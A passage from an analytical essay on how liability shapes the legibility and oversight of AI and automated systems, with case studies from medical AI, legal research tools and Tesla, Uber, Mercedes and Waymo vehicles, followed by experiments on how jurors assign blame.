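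More paperwork wouldn't necessarily help. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give readers few ways to assess fairness. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but the same could easily be true of legibility, since a radiologist deciding which scans to read twice doesn't need long documentation on software verification.

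### A system that diagnoses without a doctor

Most medical AI products assist a doctor. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises companies to market them as assistants to doctors, and Crowell & Moring gives much the same advice.

The best-known exception is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as IDx-DR, and its developer, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The company describes it as the first FDA-cleared system to provide autonomous diagnoses at the point of care without physician oversight. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends seeing a specialist, or advises another test in a year.

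Because no doctor checks the diagnosis, the developer can't easily blame a doctor for a mistake. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has long argued that developers of autonomous systems should be liable for errors that occur when clinics use the systems as intended, and has said that the company carries malpractice insurance for this. Digital Diagnostics (2023) also publicised a paper on liability, regulation and costs that Abràmoff wrote with experts from Stanford and Harvard. The commitment covers only the software's errors, so it would not apply if a clinic got a positive result and never referred the patient.

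The system is also more interpretable than many image-reading tools. It has separate detectors for the abnormalities that eye doctors look for, such as small bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further step combines their findings into a result, so no single network goes straight from a photograph to a diagnosis. An engineer who investigates a missed case can check which detector failed, even if that detector is a neural network.

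The interpretable design is useful mainly to regulators and the company's own engineers. The clinic sees hardly any of it, because the result it acts on is a referral or an all-clear. This fits the economic models reasonably well, since a liable developer saves nothing by helping users catch errors if nobody will check.

The developer tested the system in a trial of about 900 patients in primary-care clinics. It correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The FDA created a new category for this kind of software and requires makers to describe their algorithms, provide clinical performance data, train operators and test whether operators can use the product properly. The public therefore knows much more about this system's error rates than about those of most devices authorised in 2024.

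One product can't establish that accepting liability leads a company to build better-documented and more interpretable AI. The FDA had good reason to demand a careful trial regardless of the company's position on liability, since no doctor would be there to catch mistakes. Abràmoff's research group had also been building detectors for individual abnormalities years before the product reached the market, so the original design may owe more to the founder's scientific background than to fear of lawsuits. Causation could also run the other way, because a company is more willing to accept liability for a system whose errors it understands.

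The American Medical Association added outside pressure in 2019 by adopting a policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. Someone has to pay for insurance against that liability, and a developer that receives a predictable payment for each examination can build the cost of expected claims into its price. In an interview with AdvaMed (2026), the medical technology trade association, Digital Diagnostics stressed the importance of reimbursement and of having secured a dedicated billing code for autonomous AI.

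Other companies now sell autonomous systems for the same disease, so a researcher could compare their designs and liability terms within a single FDA category. That would hold much of the regulation constant, but the sample would still be very small.

### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals also use many predictive tools that the FDA has never reviewed. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

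In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, using about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. At the threshold they tested, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The model's scores were also poorly calibrated. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

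The following year the news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on orders for antibiotics, which usually mean a doctor already suspects an infection. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

So a developer may respond to evidence about quality even if it hasn't lost a lawsuit. But the evidence came from university researchers, and most hospitals couldn't have produced it themselves. The changes also seem to have mostly concerned accuracy. Training on local data may improve calibration, but it also shifts more of the work to the hospital.

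### A disclosure rule for health records, and its removal

A later US rule could have helped hospitals spot such problems earlier. The rule, HTI-1, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

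This is a limited design duty, because the attributes, often called a model card, describe the tool as a whole and not any particular output. A doctor could learn from a card that a model performs worse in patients with scarred lungs, but not which of today's results to distrust.

ONC has now decided to abolish the requirement. It proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, in December 2025 and released the final version on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the old duties still apply until then. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes both the model cards and the risk-management duties. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cut only 14, but it went ahead with removing both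 of these.

The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so we can't tell from it what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, welcomed several of the changes in general terms but didn't mention model cards.

ONC mainly argued that there was little demand for source attributes. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, quotes ONC as finding in its proposal "no publicly available evidence" that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed one. ONC also argued that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that the requirement burdened developers of certified software but did not apply to other companies selling health AI.

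If ONC is right, developers may have had little reason to supply this kind of legibility because nobody wanted it. But a lack of public evidence is weak evidence of non-use. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, and hospitals don't normally publish how often staff open model cards. Doctors were probably the wrong users to look for anyway. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but argues that the cards are really for the teams who buy tools and oversee their safety. Some public comments on the rule made the same argument, and a large majority opposed removing the cards.

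There is better evidence that buyers want the information than that they used it. California's letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Saying so takes no effort, and people who join such a coalition are likely to care about transparency more than most. The letter also reports that the coalition deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems during 2025, which at least took some effort. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance, makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital considers a new clinical tool, which shows how buyers could use them but not how many did.

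In 2022, before HTI-1, California began asking hospitals about the decision tools they bought. Their answers give some idea of what buyers obtained without a federal requirement. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had built its model, and reported that companies kept important information behind "proprietary walls". The letter gives no figures, and the hospitals had an obvious reason to blame their suppliers. But the hospitals could face liability for discriminatory decisions, and they had still often failed to obtain the information they needed to avoid them. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that pressure from buyers is not enough.

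Some buyers check AI products themselves. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 evaluated them. ONC found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it. A large university hospital can test a model on its own records or insist on disclosure in the contract, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the product as offered.

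Buyers can also learn from their reviewers once a tool is in use. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This isn't an error rate, because the system may have been right to pass some of those cases to a person. Medicare could see how much the review changed only because someone had kept the records.

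HTI-5 will create an unusually good opportunity to test the claim about mandates. Under the federal anti-discrimination rule that Luan and colleagues modelled, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. But developers of certified software will no longer have to provide the information that makes this easier.

If price pass-through works, hospitals should ask for the same information and developers should keep supplying it. A researcher could test this by comparing model cards from before and after 28 December. New tools would be the most revealing, since developers have already written cards for the old ones and can easily leave them in place. If the cards for new tools became shorter or vanished, especially for customers with little bargaining power, that would support the claim by showing that a reviewer's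 duties don't sustain legibility by themselves, though it wouldn't show that those duties had reduced it.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers also answer for work that they prepare with AI, but the products they can buy look rather different.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred similar decisions worldwide. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court already certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so these courts don't need a special rule for AI. The company that built the chatbot is normally not part of the proceedings.

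The main legal publishers advertise features that help lawyers check AI output, although the simplest version of the claim implies that developers have little reason to offer them. Their research tools search a database of real cases, write an answer and link its statements to the sources. Separate citation checkers look for cases that don't exist or that later courts have overruled.

Buyers have more influence over legal AI than over medical AI. An invented case is easy to expose, often within weeks, because the opposing lawyer or the judge can search for it and find nothing. The embarrassment falls on a named person who may also choose the software, particularly in a small firm. A missed tumour may stay hidden for months, and the radiologist who missed it probably didn't choose the tool.

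Legal publishers can also add links easily, because they had spent decades building linked databases and citation services before they added generative AI. A link to a case makes a subscription to the database more valuable, so they might have included it even without court sanctions. The technical problem is easier than in medicine, too. The basis for a legal proposition is often a paragraph that a lawyer can read, whereas an AI system may detect a pattern in a scan that no radiologist can see. Comparing legal products with medical ones therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions.

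Links also don't guarantee that errors are easy to find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 with about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to a legal database.

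An answer with a real but irrelevant citation could be more dangerous than one with an invented case. A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. One of the tools described a legal standard on abortion as current even though the Supreme Court had overruled the case it came from. The case was real, so a link to it would have worked. In De Chiara and colleagues' terms, links greatly reduce the cost of checking whether a source exists, but do much less to reduce the cost of checking whether it supports the answer.

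A randomised trial published by Schwarcz and colleagues in 2025 had more favourable results. Law students completed legal tasks with no AI, with a general reasoning model, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. The general model introduced some hallucinations into their work, while students with Vincent AI produced about as many as students with no AI. This could be because the sources helped students catch errors or because the tool made fewer errors in the first place, and the trial wasn't designed to separate the two. Both studies tested systems that are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but finding a source is still different from confirming that it supports a claim.

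Professional tools don't prevent careless review either. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, lawyers used Google's Gemini and two specialised legal products to prepare an outline for a brief. The lawyers who received the outline didn't check it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. A court-appointed official ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

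Legal AI thus fits one prediction of the economic models quite closely, that developers will invest in legibility that customers can easily see. Anyone can click on a link during a sales demonstration. Finding out how often the linked case fails to support the answer takes hundreds of questions and many hours of expert work, and customers seldom do it. When Magesh and colleagues tried to measure this, Thomson Reuters refused them access to its Westlaw research tool and granted it only after they had published their first results.

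## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Cars are a good place to test the claim about oversight mandates because some automated cars need a human supervisor and others don't, and an engineering standard sets out the difference. However, a driver may have two seconds to notice that a car is about to run a stop sign, far less than the afternoon a lawyer can spend checking an AI tool's citations.

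The engineering society SAE International publishes a standard that defines levels of driving automation, three of which are relevant here. The six levels range from no automation at Level 0 to a car that can drive itself anywhere at Level 5.

| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system can't cope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver must notice and act, with or without an alert | Tesla's Autopilot |
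| 3 | The system, under set conditions | The system asks the driver to take over and allows time for it | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The system, within its operating area | The car brings itself to a safe stop | Waymo's robotaxis |

A Level 2 driver has an unusually demanding duty as a reviewer, and is usually also the deployer because they bought the car. In *The cost of AI-driven accidents*, Zarra expects cars at Levels 2 and 3 to need more care from both makers and users, because partial automation encourages drivers to rely on it too much.

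For such a driver, legibility means being able to tell at a glance which functions are on and when they are about to fail. That requires a clear display and, at Level 3, a takeover request that comes early enough. Cameras or sensors that monitor the driver don't make the system more legible, but even a good display doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

Crash data makes an automated driving system legible to investigators after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't issue rules. By early 2018 it had asked for a standard that would make data from automated systems readily available. Fortune (2018) reported that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was working on one with the industry and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime.

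### What makers supplied at Level 2

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems. To do well, a system had to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts and, if the driver ignored them, lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. No system earned the top rating of "good". One from Lexus was "acceptable", two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", including both Tesla systems and the Level 2 system in Mercedes's C-Class. The ratings mostly concern whether a car keeps its driver attentive, so they are little evidence of how well it explains what it is doing.

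After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they suit and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. It sent its report to six companies, including Tesla, which didn't respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

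The same order quotes NHTSA's finding that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its strong steering and ease of use gave them confidence in it. NHTSA also called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver isn't in control.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them, but didn't confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. After learning of 20 crashes in updated cars, it opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

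NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. According to Electrek, the inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and has reached the stage before a possible forced recall.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best test of whether a supervising driver protects a carmaker from liability comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour for that road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

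The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had shown a message that cruise control wouldn't brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. The only later alert was a visual one 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off without explanation.

This was a failure of legibility as well as attention. Even with the car's records, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking, so a driver could hardly be expected to know. McGee testified that he understood he was responsible for watching the road, but he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

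Tesla's records showed that in three months of ownership McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. They also showed that he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The car was therefore good at detecting his inattention, but Tesla did little with the information. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the 2023 update would probably have prevented the crash, because Tesla would already have suspended McGee from using Autopilot.

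Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. In June 2025 she dismissed two of the claims but let the jury hear those about defective design and inadequate warnings. She held that a driver's admitted fault doesn't rule out a second cause. On warnings, she said the question was whether everyone knows that it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, not whether everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous.

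At trial the plaintiffs said the car should have had three further safeguards, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in arguing for Tesla's side:

- *Geofencing*, which would have kept Autopilot from working on that road.
- A camera to check that the driver was watching the road.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

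None of these would have explained Autopilot's decisions to McGee. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have limited the system or monitored the driver more closely, although they also criticized the warnings. They said the owner's manual, which Tesla had put on the car's touchscreen, was hard to find there.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

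| | Share of fault | Share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4m | None | $86.4m |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |

The plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's share from Tesla, because Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own fault. They had sued McGee separately and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025).

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, and WLF (2026), a legal foundation, argued that punitive damages made no sense when the driver was mainly to blame. The appeal was still pending in the latest update from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

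### The crash data

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explained in an earlier order. The families' lawyers asked for this data, and Tesla said it didn't have it.

The lawyers then hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from wrecked Teslas. According to FlowingData (2025), quoting the *Washington Post*, he plugged a copy of the car's Autopilot unit into his laptop and within minutes found the missing data, marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to another *Post* extract in Pixel Envy. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, ITC.ua reports.

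Tesla (2025), in its motion for a new trial, argued that the jury should never have heard about the episode. According to the motion, the judge had found no cover-up and had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs use it to argue that Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla also quotes Cummings telling reporters that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". She wasn't on the jury, so her remark is weak evidence of what persuaded it.

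The data was very useful to the plaintiffs because it showed that the car had detected the people it hit. Without it, Tesla could more easily have blamed McGee for everything. This supports Ramakrishnan's warning that good records can help the other side in court. But Tesla's failure to produce the data became part of the case against it, so hiding records can also hurt a company, at least when somebody can recover them. Few victims have lawyers who can find and pay a specialist hacker. The plaintiffs would not have needed one if Tesla had been required to store crash data in a standard, readable format.

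### How much the driver shielded Tesla

McGee's share of the fault spared Tesla $86.4 million in compensation, so having a supervising driver partly protected it. If courts always divided damages this way and never added punitive damages, Tesla would save only 33 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented. But the punitive award raised Tesla's bill to almost twice the plaintiffs' total loss. The strength of Tesla's incentive to prevent harm therefore depends heavily on the appeal.

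Blaming the driver is a stronger defense when the driver is also the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had no part in supervising the car in their case. A patient whose scan an AI tool misreads likewise has no part in supervising the tool, so the Benavides case is more relevant to medicine than the earlier trial.

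But patients have less reason than crash victims to pursue the developer, because a hospital can usually pay for a missed tumour. Hardly any driver can pay $86 million, and in 2019 Florida didn't require most drivers to insure against injuring other people, so the carmaker is often the only party worth suing for a large sum. Price pass-through is also especially weak here because of the problem Hay and Spier describe, that some users can't pay damages.

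Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. In June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled a case over a driver who died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver's own fault reduced the amount Tesla paid.

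Victims may now sue both the driver and the carmaker from the start. A Texas family did so in June 2026 after a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That should help Tesla, but McGee had also overridden part of Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

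### The safety driver in Tempe

The criminal case over a crash in Tempe, Arizona, ended differently. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Zarra recounts from the NTSB's report that the driver was watching a show on a phone and noticed Herzberg half a second before the impact. The car had detected her about six seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from an unknown object to a car to a bicycle. Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company had also turned off emergency braking while the car was driving itself, and relied on the safety driver instead.

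Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This is very close to Elish's moral crumple zone, though the driver was watching a show, which was a serious failure.

Having a safety driver didn't protect Uber from other consequences. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence. Uber also suspended testing on public roads for months. By the time testing resumed, it had added a second operator and live monitoring of the operators' attention, and had re-enabled emergency braking. Uber made these improvements even though prosecutors blamed the safety driver. It had strong reasons to, because it needed public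 permission to keep testing and the NTSB was about to publish a detailed account of its failures. Neither reason applies to most companies whose customers make a mistake with an AI tool.

### Level 3 and Mercedes's promise

Mercedes's Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in Nevada and California. It drove the car in motorway traffic, initially at up to 60 kilometres per hour in Germany and 40 miles per hour in the United States. The driver could watch a film but had to stay awake and ready to take over.

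Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes caused by the system failing while the driver was using it properly. The promise didn't cover every crash, though some headlines suggested it did. A carmaker already owes compensation for defects, and German law still makes the car's keeper, and so the keeper's insurer, pay the victim initially. But after the promise, Mercedes couldn't easily argue that the driver should have been watching, since it had told drivers they didn't have to.

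Drive Pilot was more legible than a typical Level 2 system. When the driver had to take over, it gave about ten seconds' notice with lights, sounds and tugs on the seat belt, and stopped the car if nobody responded. It also recorded when it was driving and when it had alerted the driver, so that investigators could establish who had control. Mercedes's own Level 2 system had been rated "poor".

Regulation explains much of the system's legibility, so the case is weaker evidence than it looks that a company which accepts liability builds more legible products. A United Nations rule for this kind of system, which Germany applies, already required the takeover requests, checks that the driver was available and the event recorder, and makers couldn't sell the system in Germany without them. This design duty probably had more effect on these features than Mercedes's statement about liability.

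In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of low demand and high cost, and concentrated on an advanced Level 2 system. This suggests that buyers won't pay much for freedom from liability in a system that works mainly in slow traffic, though it can't show what they would pay for it in a more useful one. In theory, buyers should value that freedom. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021), for example, models drivers who buy fully autonomous cars partly to transfer liability to the maker.

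### Driverless services

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to blame, and passengers aren't supposed to supervise. The company publishes more safety data than Tesla. Its website compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities and offers the underlying data for download. In 2025 its researchers reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

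Tesla also publishes figures comparing miles between crashes with and without its driver-assistance systems. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, so these figures show much less about whether Autopilot makes driving safer. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's report misrepresented accident rates.

Waymo's disclosures show how often its cars crash, which is similar to reporting a medical device's error rate. They wouldn't help a passenger work out why a car had stopped in the middle of a junction. In 2022 the company persuaded a California court to block the release of documents it considered trade secrets, which described how its cars handle emergencies.

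Waymo's openness may have more to do with its business than with liability. The company needs regulators' permission to operate and has to persuade people to ride in a car with no driver. Good crash figures help with both. A company with worse figures would have less reason to publish them.

The case of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows that removing the human reviewer doesn't make a company open. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later paid federal penalties, including a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

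### Liability and the other pressures on carmakers

General Motors and Tesla sold Level 2 systems under the same American liability law, but designed them very differently. From its launch in 2017, GM's Super Cruise used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and worked only on motorways GM had mapped. Those are two of the three safeguards the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said Tesla should have provided. They were clearly possible, although the Chamber of Commerce is right that they were not standard in 2019.

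The companies face the same liability rules, so those rules can't explain the difference between them, but Tesla's business model might. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads because their cars collected data that the company used to improve the software. Elon Musk, its chief executive, acknowledged that customers supplied such data. Geofencing would have reduced the amount of data collected. Tesla also marketed itself as a company about to achieve full autonomy, while GM's Cadillac brand had less to lose by telling buyers that its system had limits.

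Tesla's most visible improvements followed action by regulators. The 2023 recall came almost two years before the *Benavides* verdict. In July 2022, California's motor vehicle department brought a case against Tesla's sales licence over the company's marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. The verdict six months earlier may have added to the pressure, but the threat to the licence was more direct.

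Liability may still have had an effect. Tesla was already facing lawsuits before the recall, and a company may improve a product because it expects to lose in court. Lawsuits can also delay improvements if a maker fears that an update will be used as evidence against it, and Tesla argued that the jury in *Benavides* should not hear about the recall.

The Chamber of Commerce predicts a worse effect. It argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without three more, and that carmakers will respond by leaving such technologies out. It also points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there and cause a crash behind it. That is a fair objection to one of the three safeguards, but a much weaker argument against monitoring the driver.

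### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain decides in advance who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. The safety principles behind that test must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Once an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, so if it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company behind the system. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. They must also respond to a request to take over, and lose the immunity if they ignore it for too long. A licensed operator must oversee journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides.

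Under a 2018 law, an injured person claims from the car's insurer and doesn't have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. Insurers see many crashes and can afford experts, so they are better placed than individual victims to get a maker to pay for a dangerous design.

The Act places several duties on companies that bear directly on legibility:

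- A company must take responsibility for each authorised car and satisfy the government that it has the reputation and money to do so.
- If the car may need its user to take over, it must make the request clearly and allow enough time.
- Companies must give regulators safety information. Withholding it or giving false information is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury.
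- Companies may not market a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself when the government hasn't authorised it to.

The marketing rule would cover a name like "Autopilot" if the name confused drivers, and the information rule is aimed at conduct like Cruise's. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how makers will respond.

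The Act's sharp line between authorised and unauthorised cars could discourage makers from seeking authorisation. McGee's car would not have qualified, so in Britain he would still have been the driver, with all of a driver's legal duties. A maker takes on the Act's heavier responsibilities only if it seeks authorisation. It could instead sell a system that handles almost every journey, call it driver assistance, and leave the customer responsible for the rare moment when it fails. Such a system would be especially hard to supervise, because a driver who hasn't had to intervene for months is unlikely to be ready, and the Act wouldn't require it to give clear takeover requests.

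## Experiments with jurors and reviewers

A carmaker that leaves its customer responsible for the rare failure is relying on juries to blame the customer. Researchers can test that assumption by describing an accident to people and asking who was at fault. They can also watch doctors and loan officers work with AI tools to see whether explanations and confidence figures help them catch errors, and whether they want such help.

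### Blame when the person and the machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about cars that kill a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to swerve and the backup failed to step in, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility.

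The presence of a human also reduced the blame on the machine, even though the machine made the same mistake each time. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 68 if its backup was also a machine and 57 if its backup was a person. A second study found a larger gap, with 76 for a fully automated car and 60 for one with a human backup. This supports the argument's step that the developer's exposure falls because a person was supposed to be watching. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could be too lenient on the makers of such cars, and suggest federal rules instead.

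A rating is not a damages award, though. Participants could blame everyone heavily at once, whereas a jury usually has to divide the fault.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories about generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants split the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that a court can't assign fault to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

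Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved some of its share to the victim or the user rather than giving it all to the company. Many of these just scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 the victim or the user gained more than that. In one of those 26, the participant had given the AI 15%. After reassigning it, they had raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and had cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

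Jurors who are angry at a machine may therefore be lenient toward the company behind it. The study treats the developer and the deployer as one company, and most of the users in it are not professionals with a duty to check the machine's output, so it can't show how jurors would divide blame between a radiologist and a developer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a theory of blame that applies more directly to oversight. It holds that people who cause harm by accident get more blame if they had an obligation to prevent it, and more still if they also had the capacity to. Participants said which of these applied to each party. The party that the theory ranked as more blameworthy received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% by chance. An oversight mandate gives a radiologist the obligation, and a legible tool adds the capacity. The theory therefore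 predicts that a legible tool would shift blame to the radiologist, as Wei and colleagues assumed when they compared the Oracle with the AI Colleague. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary capacity at random, so their evidence is only correlational.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) varied explanations directly in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. The rejection came with no explanation, with the explanation that she lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was a woman. Citing her lack of experience made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed the system, its developer or the firm using it. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the firm.

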